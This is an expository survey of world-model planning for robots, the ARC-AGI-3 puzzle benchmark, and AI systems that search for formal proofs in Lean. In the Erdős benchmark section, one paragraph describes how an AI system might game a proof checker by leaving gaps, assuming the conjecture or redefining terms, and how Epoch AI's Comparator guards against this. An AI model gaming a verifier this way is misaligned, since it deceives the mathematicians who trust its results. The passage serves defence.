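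Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, constructed a case in which a perfect planner never moves at all. Its possible states lie on the curve (s, s²), and the goal is at s = 2, the point (2, 4). Each action can leave s as it is or increase it by up to 1/8. The planner predicts exactly, finds the best possible sequence of five actions, and scores it by the squared distance from the goal:

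D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

Suppose it starts at s = −1. The table shows what happens if it moves forward as fast as it can.

| Actions | Position on the curve | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 18.0 |
| 5 | (−0.375, 0.14) | 20.5 |
| 10 | (0.25, 0.06) | 18.6 |
| 11 | (0.375, 0.14) | 17.5 |
| 24 | (2, 4) | 0 |

The curve dips before it climbs to the goal, so any advance within the planner's five-action horizon ends farther from the goal than where it started. Standing still is therefore the best choice every time the planner replans. It would have to plan eleven actions ahead to find an advance that ends closer to the goal. Placing intermediate targets along the curve, each reachable within five actions, solves the problem without changing the model or the search.

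The remedy could therefore be a longer horizon, nearer targets or a better measure of progress. Longer horizons require more computation and let errors build up, so most of the proposals that follow change the target or the measure.

### Subgoals from old recordings

Liu and colleagues' own method takes its subgoals from the recordings used to train the world model. It looks for a stretch of recording that begins with an image similar to the current one and ends with an image similar to the goal, then uses the frame five actions into that stretch as the subgoal. It repeats this process after at most five actions. On four simulated tasks with distant goals, the method raised a cross-entropy planner's average success rate from 9.2 to 59.8 per cent without new training. Two rounds of search toward a subgoal worked better than 30 rounds toward the final goal.

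This gives a planner nearby targets without an expert in the same episode, but it requires recordings that contain a suitable route. In these tests, the program also received the number of actions to the goal.

A simpler program in the same comparison is a useful check on the value of planning. It copied the next five actions from the closest recording without predicting anything, and succeeded in 83.0 per cent of trials, far more than the cross-entropy planner with subgoals. When Liu and colleagues displaced the starting position slightly, copying fell to 65.6 per cent. A version that used the world model to choose among eight recorded action sequences fell from 83.8 to 72.3 per cent. On a task that required pushing a T-shaped block, copying succeeded in only 18.0 per cent of the displaced trials, compared with 64.8 per cent for the cross-entropy planner with subgoals. Prediction became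 useful when the recordings did not quite fit the situation, but imitation was otherwise enough.

### Goals in words

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the goal photograph with a written instruction. It used a network trained to find videos that match a text. The network represents videos and sentences in the same way, so a program can compare them directly. A predictor estimates how the network would represent the video that follows a given movement, and the planner picks the movement whose predicted representation best matches the instruction. The predictor learned from robot recordings without any text.

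This planner succeeded on 87 per cent of 288 unfamiliar instructions in a simulated test. Each instruction named one of four cubes and a destination. Ten vision-language-action policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22 per cent, and the best reached 47 per cent. The policies had averaged 90 per cent on the training tasks. In the new scenes, they still made competent movements but took the wrong cube or put it in the wrong place.

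The test was designed to measure only whether a system understood the instruction. Every correct movement appeared in the demonstrations, and the planner only had to choose among twelve recorded candidates. An imitation policy had learned all the correct movements, but it had to produce the right one as well as choose it.

A second simulated test used more realistic scenes and a version of the model trained on real robot data. The planner completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, given a goal photograph and the same candidate movements, completed only 25 because it kept choosing the wrong object or destination. The policy π0.5 completed 37 under a lenient rule that counted an object as picked up even if it later fell. So V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo does not extend to every imitation policy.

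On a real Franka arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 trials with instructions such as "pick up the drink". A system that interprets the instruction with a large vision-language model and then uses a conventional motion planner completed 52, so the two performed about equally well.

In both of these later tests, the planner had a good deal of help. Separate programs worked out where the arm could grip each object and how to get there without a collision. The world model chose from 16 finished movements, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC had to search thousands of random ones. People also gave separate instructions for picking up and putting down, so they still supplied the subgoals, although these were now easier to write. In a simpler pushing task, Li and colleagues used their model to guide a cross-entropy search. The robot moved the right cube by at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved a wrong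 one.

### Tree search over a learned visual model

Another response is to look much further ahead. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) combined a learned video model with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses. A person steered a robot arm for about four hours, pushing objects around with no particular aim. From recordings of these sessions, one network learned to predict the next camera image, and another learned to propose movements like the person's.

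Each branch of the tree is a short burst of movement from the second network. This reduces the endless choice of movements to a few and keeps the search close to the video model's training data, where its predictions are more reliable. The search simulated sequences of 80 to 300 steps and found a plan in under five minutes on average.

The researchers tested the planner on pushing a T-shaped block to the centre of a board from 100 starting positions. It brought the block within 5 cm of the target, at roughly the right angle, in 92 per cent of the tests. The better of two imitation policies, each trained on fewer than 100 demonstrations, succeeded in 70 per cent. The planner measured progress with a network that had learned from demonstration videos how far along a task is. When it used geometric distance instead, its success rate fell to 81 per cent, which fits the argument that planners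 need a measure of progress.

But the 92 per cent is weak evidence about a real arm, because these tests took place inside the learned video model. The planner searched for actions that succeed in that model, and the same model was then used to check whether they had succeeded, so its errors could raise the score. The model's design comes from DIAMOND, the Atari agent whose own model of Pong was too unreliable for training a new policy to play the game. The robot did carry out some of the plans, with model predictive control correcting small deviations, but Khorrambakht and colleagues show these runs only as examples and give no success rate.

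### Learning from ten failures

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) replaces the distance score with the judgement of a vision-language model. This model looks at the scene and proposes a simple movement, such as taking the gripper to a point above a basket. A world model then generates a video of the result. The vision-language model inspects the video and corrects the proposal, for instance by raising the gripper if the video shows it hitting the rim. The system then simulates several slightly different versions of the movement with the world model, and the vision-language model picks the one to carry out. The vision-language model can approve a detour that a distance score would reject.

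In the real-world test, a Franka arm had to put a green or a purple can into a white basket. Before the test, the system attempted the task ten times with the green can and failed each time. The researchers used recordings of these attempts to adapt the world model. The planner then succeeded in 65 per cent of 40 trials. Without imagined videos, the same planner succeeded in 10 per cent, and π0.5 never succeeded.

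The comparison with the version that lacks a world model is the most informative because it isolates the effect of imagining the outcome. It also shows why failures are worth recording. A world model learns from ten failed attempts what happens when a can hits the rim of a basket, even though a policy that imitated them would learn to fail. The system drew on more than the ten attempts, which refined an existing world model. The vision-language model supplied broad knowledge, and people had written the basic operations for gripping and releasing.

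Simulated tests showed a similar pattern. When the objects were in new places, the planner succeeded in 82 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 1.7 per cent. π0.5 often reached for the spot where the object had been during training. When a task combined two that π0.5 knew, it usually finished the first and then stopped, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next. The planner completed 72 per cent of these combined tasks, compared with 9.6 per cent for π0.5 and 42 per cent for the version without imagined videos.

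### Policies that act without search

The researchers who built the planners also designed most of these tests. Imitation policies fail in them mainly when something has changed since training. On familiar tasks, the policies do well and act much faster than the planners. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, produces 50 actions at a time, while V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan one.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether the two methods could work together. They trained π0 on thirteen of their tasks and used it to generate eight sequences of actions at each step. They then used the world model to predict the result of each sequence and select the one that came closest to the next subgoal.

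| Tasks | π0 alone | π0 with the world model choosing | World-model planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen main tasks | 65% | 77% | 76% |
| Four variants of familiar tasks | 25% | 49% | 99% |
| Four tasks with new objects or motions | 2.5% | 6% | 10% |

The table shows that the world model can pick out a policy's better suggestions. Because the methods in the last two columns used expert subgoals and π0 alone did not, the table cannot show that planning is better than imitation. On seven tasks where π0 had room to improve, the learned model achieved 82 per cent of the gain that the exact simulator achieved in the same role. An untrained predictor with the same subgoals made π0 perform worse.

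All three did badly on the new tasks, such as hammering a nail. The planner had subgoals for these tasks too, but it could not find actions that would reach them. It was choosing among the policy's suggestions, and those were all bad.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect planning to carry over to new tasks better than imitation. Objects move the same way whatever the task, so every recorded movement improves a world model for all tasks. A demonstration shows the right action only for its own task, so an imitator's data is divided among tasks. They prove that, in an idealised world with a finite number of states, a planner's error need not grow with the number of tasks, while an imitator's can.

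The proof assumes that the planner can tell whether it has succeeded at a task it has never seen. It also shows an advantage for planning only when there are very many tasks. Ignoring constants, the threshold for a world with a thousand states, ten actions, ten steps per task and a permitted error of 0.1 would be about a billion tasks. Outside the instruction-following benchmark, the robots in these experiments faced at most a few dozen tasks in each test, so the theorem does not explain their results.

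## Games whose goal and rules are not stated

The robot arms received their goal as a photograph or an instruction. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, gives the player only a small coloured grid and a few controls. The player must work out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. At release, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, another model scored 62.7 per cent under the benchmark's standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with software that kept a fuller record of the model's earlier work.

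The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so the player can take any amount of time to think.

### One level of Locksmith

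One of the public games, ls20, has the nickname Locksmith. It shows a map of walls and floor from above, with a small block on it, a figure in the lower left corner and a bar near the edge. A first attempt might go like this:

1. The player presses the first key. The block moves up one step and the bar gets a little shorter.
2. The other three keys move the block down, left and right. When it is against a wall, it stays where it is.
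3. The player steers the block onto an odd-looking tile, and the figure in the corner turns.
4. Elsewhere on the map, a box contains a similar figure, turned a different way. Walking into the box does not end the level.
5. The player goes back to the tile and steps on it until the two figures match.
6. The player walks into the box again. This time the level ends and the next one begins.

The player can now infer that the figure in the corner is a key, the tile rotates it and the box is a lock. The bar limits the number of moves, and a player who runs out loses one of three lives. Later levels add tiles that change the key in other ways. A PDDL file would state these rules, but here the player has to discover them. Random actions complete this level about once in 355 tries.

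### How the foundation chose the games

An opening level is meant to teach the game, so the designers accept an occasional lucky win there. On later levels, random play must succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers assume only that players have what the foundation calls core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

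The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. The foundation does not count results on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human solutions.

In the human tests, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. They got no instructions and one attempt per game, with a 30-minute limit. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of about ten people completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that everyone could. In the results listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, five of ten players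 finished all nine levels of wa30, one of the public games.

### Scoring by number of actions

A player who tries everything will eventually win many games by luck, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the system took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. (The formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows 1.32 for a level, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 1.15.)

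Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, and the game's score is the weighted average of its level scores. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games. Suppose a system completes four of six levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
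| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the score is 5.5 / 21, or 26 per cent. Even if the system had used fewer actions than people on all four levels, it could not have scored more than 10 / 21, or 48 per cent.

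The baseline was originally the second-best person's result on each level. ARC Prize later changed it to the median result and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on the hardest levels it probably reflects a better player than the typical person.

### Results from March to December 2026

Completing only the first level of a six-level game at human speed earns 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, for that game. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50 per cent under the revised rules. It would have scored about the same by completing only the first level at human speed in one game out of ten and scoring zero in the rest. The next generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent at first, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

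Then scores rose quickly. The table gives results under two sets of conditions, "Standard" and "Provider Adapter".

| Reported | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
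| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from the foundation's results page for that model, *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. With retained context, the games no longer show which of the leading models is better, but they still do under the standard conditions.

### What a harness keeps

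A language model needs a program called a *harness* to play a game. The harness sends the model each new frame, passes the model's chosen action to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model receives on the next turn. A game can take hundreds of turns and each frame has 4,096 cells, so a complete record soon becomes too long for the model to read.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model has to write down whatever it will need on later turns. If it works out in its private reasoning that a tile turns the key but leaves this out of its reply, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces it with a shorter version, a process OpenAI calls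 compaction.

Astra's results suggest that the Standard harness tests record-keeping as much as the discovery of rules. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off there should be little private reasoning to keep, so most of the benefit at that setting presumably came from the retained conversation. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter.

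The model also affects the score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But Sol's standard score was only 7.8 per cent, and even triple that is far below Astra's 99.9 per cent. Some news reports exaggerated the improvement by comparing these two scores directly, although they came from different harnesses.

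Other harnesses include help specific to the games. In an early test, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0 on a further game, bp35. The foundation concluded that such tools do not carry over reliably to new games, and it keeps their results on a separate leaderboard.

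### Blind search, written programs and notes

The first successful programs searched without understanding the game. StochasticGoose, from the Swiss company Tufa Labs, won the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview competition. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those. The runner-up built a map of every state it had reached. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the contest ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

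Scoring by the square of efficiency ended this approach. If people need 50 actions for a level and a program needs 5,000, the program scores 0.01 per cent, and the official tests would stop it at 250 actions, five times the human number. The Tufa Labs team discussed why StochasticGoose's performance collapsed once actions counted towards the score in an interview with the podcast host Scarfe. The company's next system, The Duck, used a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code. It won ARC Prize's first milestone prize of 2026. Tufa Labs also won the year's competition on the fully private games, with 72.56 per cent.

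Some exploration is still worth the extra actions. In a six-level game, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human on level 1 loses only 3.6 per cent of the total score, and what it learns there can save actions on every later level. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between speed and depth, and proposes an agent that builds a model of the game before it plans.

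*Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program reproducing the rules of each unknown game, so it can plan with the program instead of using up real moves. Its tests covered all 25 public games, so the results are useful for studying the method but don't measure how the agent would do on hidden games.

Astra did something similar when it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, much as PLANEX checked each step of a STRIPS plan. The language model wrote the world model and the search, whereas people had supplied both for STRIPS.

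Without code, Astra kept its model of the game in its notes. ARC Prize found that it had invented a shorthand for objects, positions and plans. In s5i5, a game with coloured bars that change length, one note gives a three-step plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Such notes can be wrong, but the next frame shows whether a prediction was right. Explicit models and reasoning in text therefore differ less than they seem to, and both replace trial and error in the game with trial and error that uses no game actions.

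With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted.

### Saturation and general intelligence

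OpenAI states in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters at the launch briefing to "the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence). The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

These positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated, meaning that almost no room remains for higher scores. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which no puzzle game measures. The foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability for one family of skills.

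A more substantial disagreement is whether the adapter score should count. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics object to the harness because it is proprietary and rival developers cannot use it. But Gemini 4 Argon's score later rose by a similar amount with its own adapter, so the benefit is not limited to OpenAI. The foundation had mainly worried about harnesses that contain human knowledge of the games, and retained reasoning contains none. Human testers also remembered what they had worked out earlier. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a system can discover an unstated goal, while the Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

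Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but it could still have practised on thousands of invented games with the same kind of grid and controls. The foundation suspects that leading models had been trained heavily, intentionally or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used those puzzles' number code for colours although nobody had told it the code.

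### A goal that the game still contains

Astra needed far less experience of each game than the 100,000 interactions that Atari 100k allows. But the input is only one small grid and a handful of controls. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a player can trust a rule after seeing it work once or twice. Only actions in the game count, not the thinking between them.

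The foundation's standard prompt includes the words "Your goal is to win", so the model starts with a goal but has to find out what the winning condition is. The game contains a perfect checker, which ends the level as soon as that condition is met.

Most of this discovery takes place on the first level, which the designers deliberately made easy. A player who opens the lock there, even by accident, has seen what winning looks like and can look for another lock on level 2. The first level is worth less than a twentieth of the score, so most of the score comes from later levels, where the main difficulty is learning the new rules and planning with them. But a system that never finds the first lock scores nothing for the whole game.

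## Mathematical proof as search

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 can detect a win, but players aren't told the winning condition. In formal mathematics, by contrast, the theorem states the final goal in full and a program can check any proposed proof, so an AI system only has to find the steps. In 2024, a Google DeepMind program working in formal mathematics solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. By late 2026, AI systems had settled questions that had been open for decades, but many of their published proofs had not been formally checked by a program.

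### A proof in three steps

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Its kernel, a small piece of code that users have to trust, checks every step. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes Lean's shared library, Mathlib, as covering much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

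This Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
example (m n a b : ℕ) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  use a + b
  rw [hm, hn]
  ring
```

The first two lines set out the problem. Given that m is twice a and n is twice b, the goal is to show that m + n is twice some number c. Each of the last three lines is a *tactic*, a step that changes the remaining goal.

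| Tactic | What it does | Goal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | some c exists with m + n = 2 × c |
| `use a + b` | proposes a value for c | m + n = 2 × (a + b) |
| `rw [hm, hn]` | replaces m and n using the assumptions | 2 × a + 2 × b = 2 × (a + b) |
| `ring` | applies the ordinary rules of algebra | none |

In planning terms, the assumptions and remaining goals form the state, a tactic is an action, and the kernel is the checker. Lean computes the effect of every tactic, so a search program has a perfect world model. Lean rejects tactics that do not apply, much as VAL rejects an action whose precondition fails.

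Lean can accept a tactic that leaves an unprovable goal. If the proof had begun with `use a`, the remaining goal would have been m + n = 2 × a, which is false unless n is zero. The program would have to go back and try something else, and it could put infinitely many expressions after `use`. Proof search therefore needs a policy that proposes sensible tactics and a value estimate for the goals they leave.

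### AlphaProof's search and training

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Its network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the resulting goals are. A tree search tries the suggested tactics, and Lean checks whether each one is valid, as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal.

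*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that search must be adapted for proofs because some tactics split a goal into subgoals, and the program must prove all of them. To prove that a number is both even and greater than ten, for example, it must prove each property, while a chess player needs only one good move in each position. AlphaProof works first on the subgoal with the worst value estimate, because the proof can't be finished until its hardest part is proved. The subgoals come from the tactics the program chooses, not from a person.

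People have written too few Lean proofs to train a system like AlphaProof, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. It translated about a million problems. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the research paper on AlphaProof, reports 80 million formal statements, so the model presumably produced many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. A bad translation probably did little harm at this stage, because a statement that misses the original meaning can still be good practice.

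AlphaProof was rewarded on every problem for finding a proof that Lean accepts, and it received the theorem as an input. It can therefore take a new goal at run time, which AlphaZero cannot do.

For the contest problems, AlphaProof also used *test-time training*. It generated variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the successful proofs until it could solve the original. If the original were a claim about all whole numbers, a variation might cover only the even ones or ask for a weaker bound. The program could therefore create its own training data for a problem that had no solved examples. This method requires an automatic checker because no person could check proofs of so many variations in time.

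AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

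People first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, which was Lean for AlphaProof. Some problems ask for an unknown answer, such as every number with a certain property, so the programs had to find the answer as well as the proof. AlphaProof generated possible answers and tried to prove or disprove each one.

### Agents that write whole proofs

A year later, the translation was no longer necessary for this contest. Liu reports that an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO within the time limits, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold. People had to grade the proofs because no program could check them exactly.

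Formal systems also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them used Lean to solve all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

*OEIS Open* (2026) describes a larger agent that uses AlphaProof as a component. Language models write proof sketches, which are Lean files with the word `sorry` marking each gap. They can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, and the search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes validation. The language models choose the subgoals, whereas people had to choose them for Dreamer 4 and the robot arm.

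Explicit tree search may matter less as language models improve. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports tests on 423 program specifications, in which models had to prove in Lean that a program meets its specification. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, succeeded on 95.0 per cent using a simpler loop of writing and revising. No other model did as well, and GPT-5.4 used a great many tokens.

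### Sixty-eight open problems

Contest problems have known solutions, so they cannot show whether a system can find a proof that nobody has found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test built by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website devoted to Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

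GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, but the computing cost more than $220,000. It solved the original two every time it tried them. For most of the conjectures, trying again did not help, and Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them without solving any.

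One of the three additional solutions disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, though the proof does not show how large the set must be to reach a given fraction.

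An AI system could try to pass the checker without proving the conjecture, by leaving a gap, assuming the conjecture, or redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. If "prime" meant "equal to 2", for example, many hard questions about primes would become easy. Epoch AI therefore uses a separate program, Comparator, which accepts a proof only if its statement and definitions match the trusted originals. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

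People and AI systems have since solved more of the problems outside the fixed-budget test, bringing the total to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results from about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to roughly one problem, the manuscripts contain claimed solutions to about one in eleven problems. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell which kinds are hard for it.

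Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. The rest had prose arguments. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Lean would reject a step that depended on a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

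Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he expects errors, some possibly serious, and is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Liu reports that a checking agent his group built found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints he lists. This finding supports Sutherland's concern, although the agent is itself based on a language model and a mistake in a paper need not invalidate its theorem.

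The 722 manuscripts have not had a complete outside review. Some other results from 2026 have been checked more thoroughly. The table follows Liu's account, except for the Erdős conjectures.

| Result | Form of the proof | Outside checks by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of a conjecture on distances between points (OpenAI, May) | prose | nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on polynomial maps (found with Claude, July) | an explicit formula | verified within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant |
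| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere (produced with Claude, August) | 108 pages of prose, later formalised in Lean | experts consider it plausible and are still examining it |
| Five Erdős conjectures (GPT-6 Astra, September) | Lean | Epoch AI's checker accepted all five |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | prose and about 230,000 lines of Lean | researchers dispute whether the two match |
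| The same equations without an outside force (produced with AI help, November) | prose and about 600,000 lines of Lean | none, and the numerical part is unpublished |

Liu also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note, but it is too early to treat the problem as settled.

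### When the formal statement misses the meaning

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for whole numbers from zero upward. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is then false, because (3 − 5) + 5 gives 5. A disproof of the claim would rely on this convention and would not apply to ordinary subtraction.

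Ambiguity in the original question causes similar trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier agent that worked on an Erdős problem about the density of a set. "Density" has several technical meanings, and the agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another. A third version remains open. People can catch such problems by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch AI had translated automatically. Most of the others came from *Formal Conjectures*, a public library whose users are asked to report mistranslations.

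A Lean proof can also differ from the paper published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, examines OpenAI's September proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code it cites, so the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is right. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who reads the paper to understand it may be studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

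In October, OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It presented the result as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description specifically excludes this weak kind of existence unless it comes with further properties. A committee of physicists has compared the Lean code with the claims in prose, but that does not answer Woit's objection, because if he is right, even a flawless formal proof would leave the prize problem open.

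### Goals without an exact checker

Lean accepts any valid proof, whether or not the theorem is new or worth proving. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728 in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the system's developers and users had found no earlier solution, but Liu describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods. Another Erdős problem that AI "solved" that month had already appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012.

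Choosing what to prove is also part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. An agent that divides a theorem into lemmas does some of this work, but it can judge the lemmas by whether they help prove the theorem, a test that a mathematician looking for a new question doesn't have.

For OpenAI's October release, its model produced hundreds of proofs. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop". Other readers were less critical, and one noted that the papers he had seen did a better job of citing earlier work. But even a correct proof can be almost useless to other mathematicians if they cannot follow it, and Lean does not score proofs for clarity.

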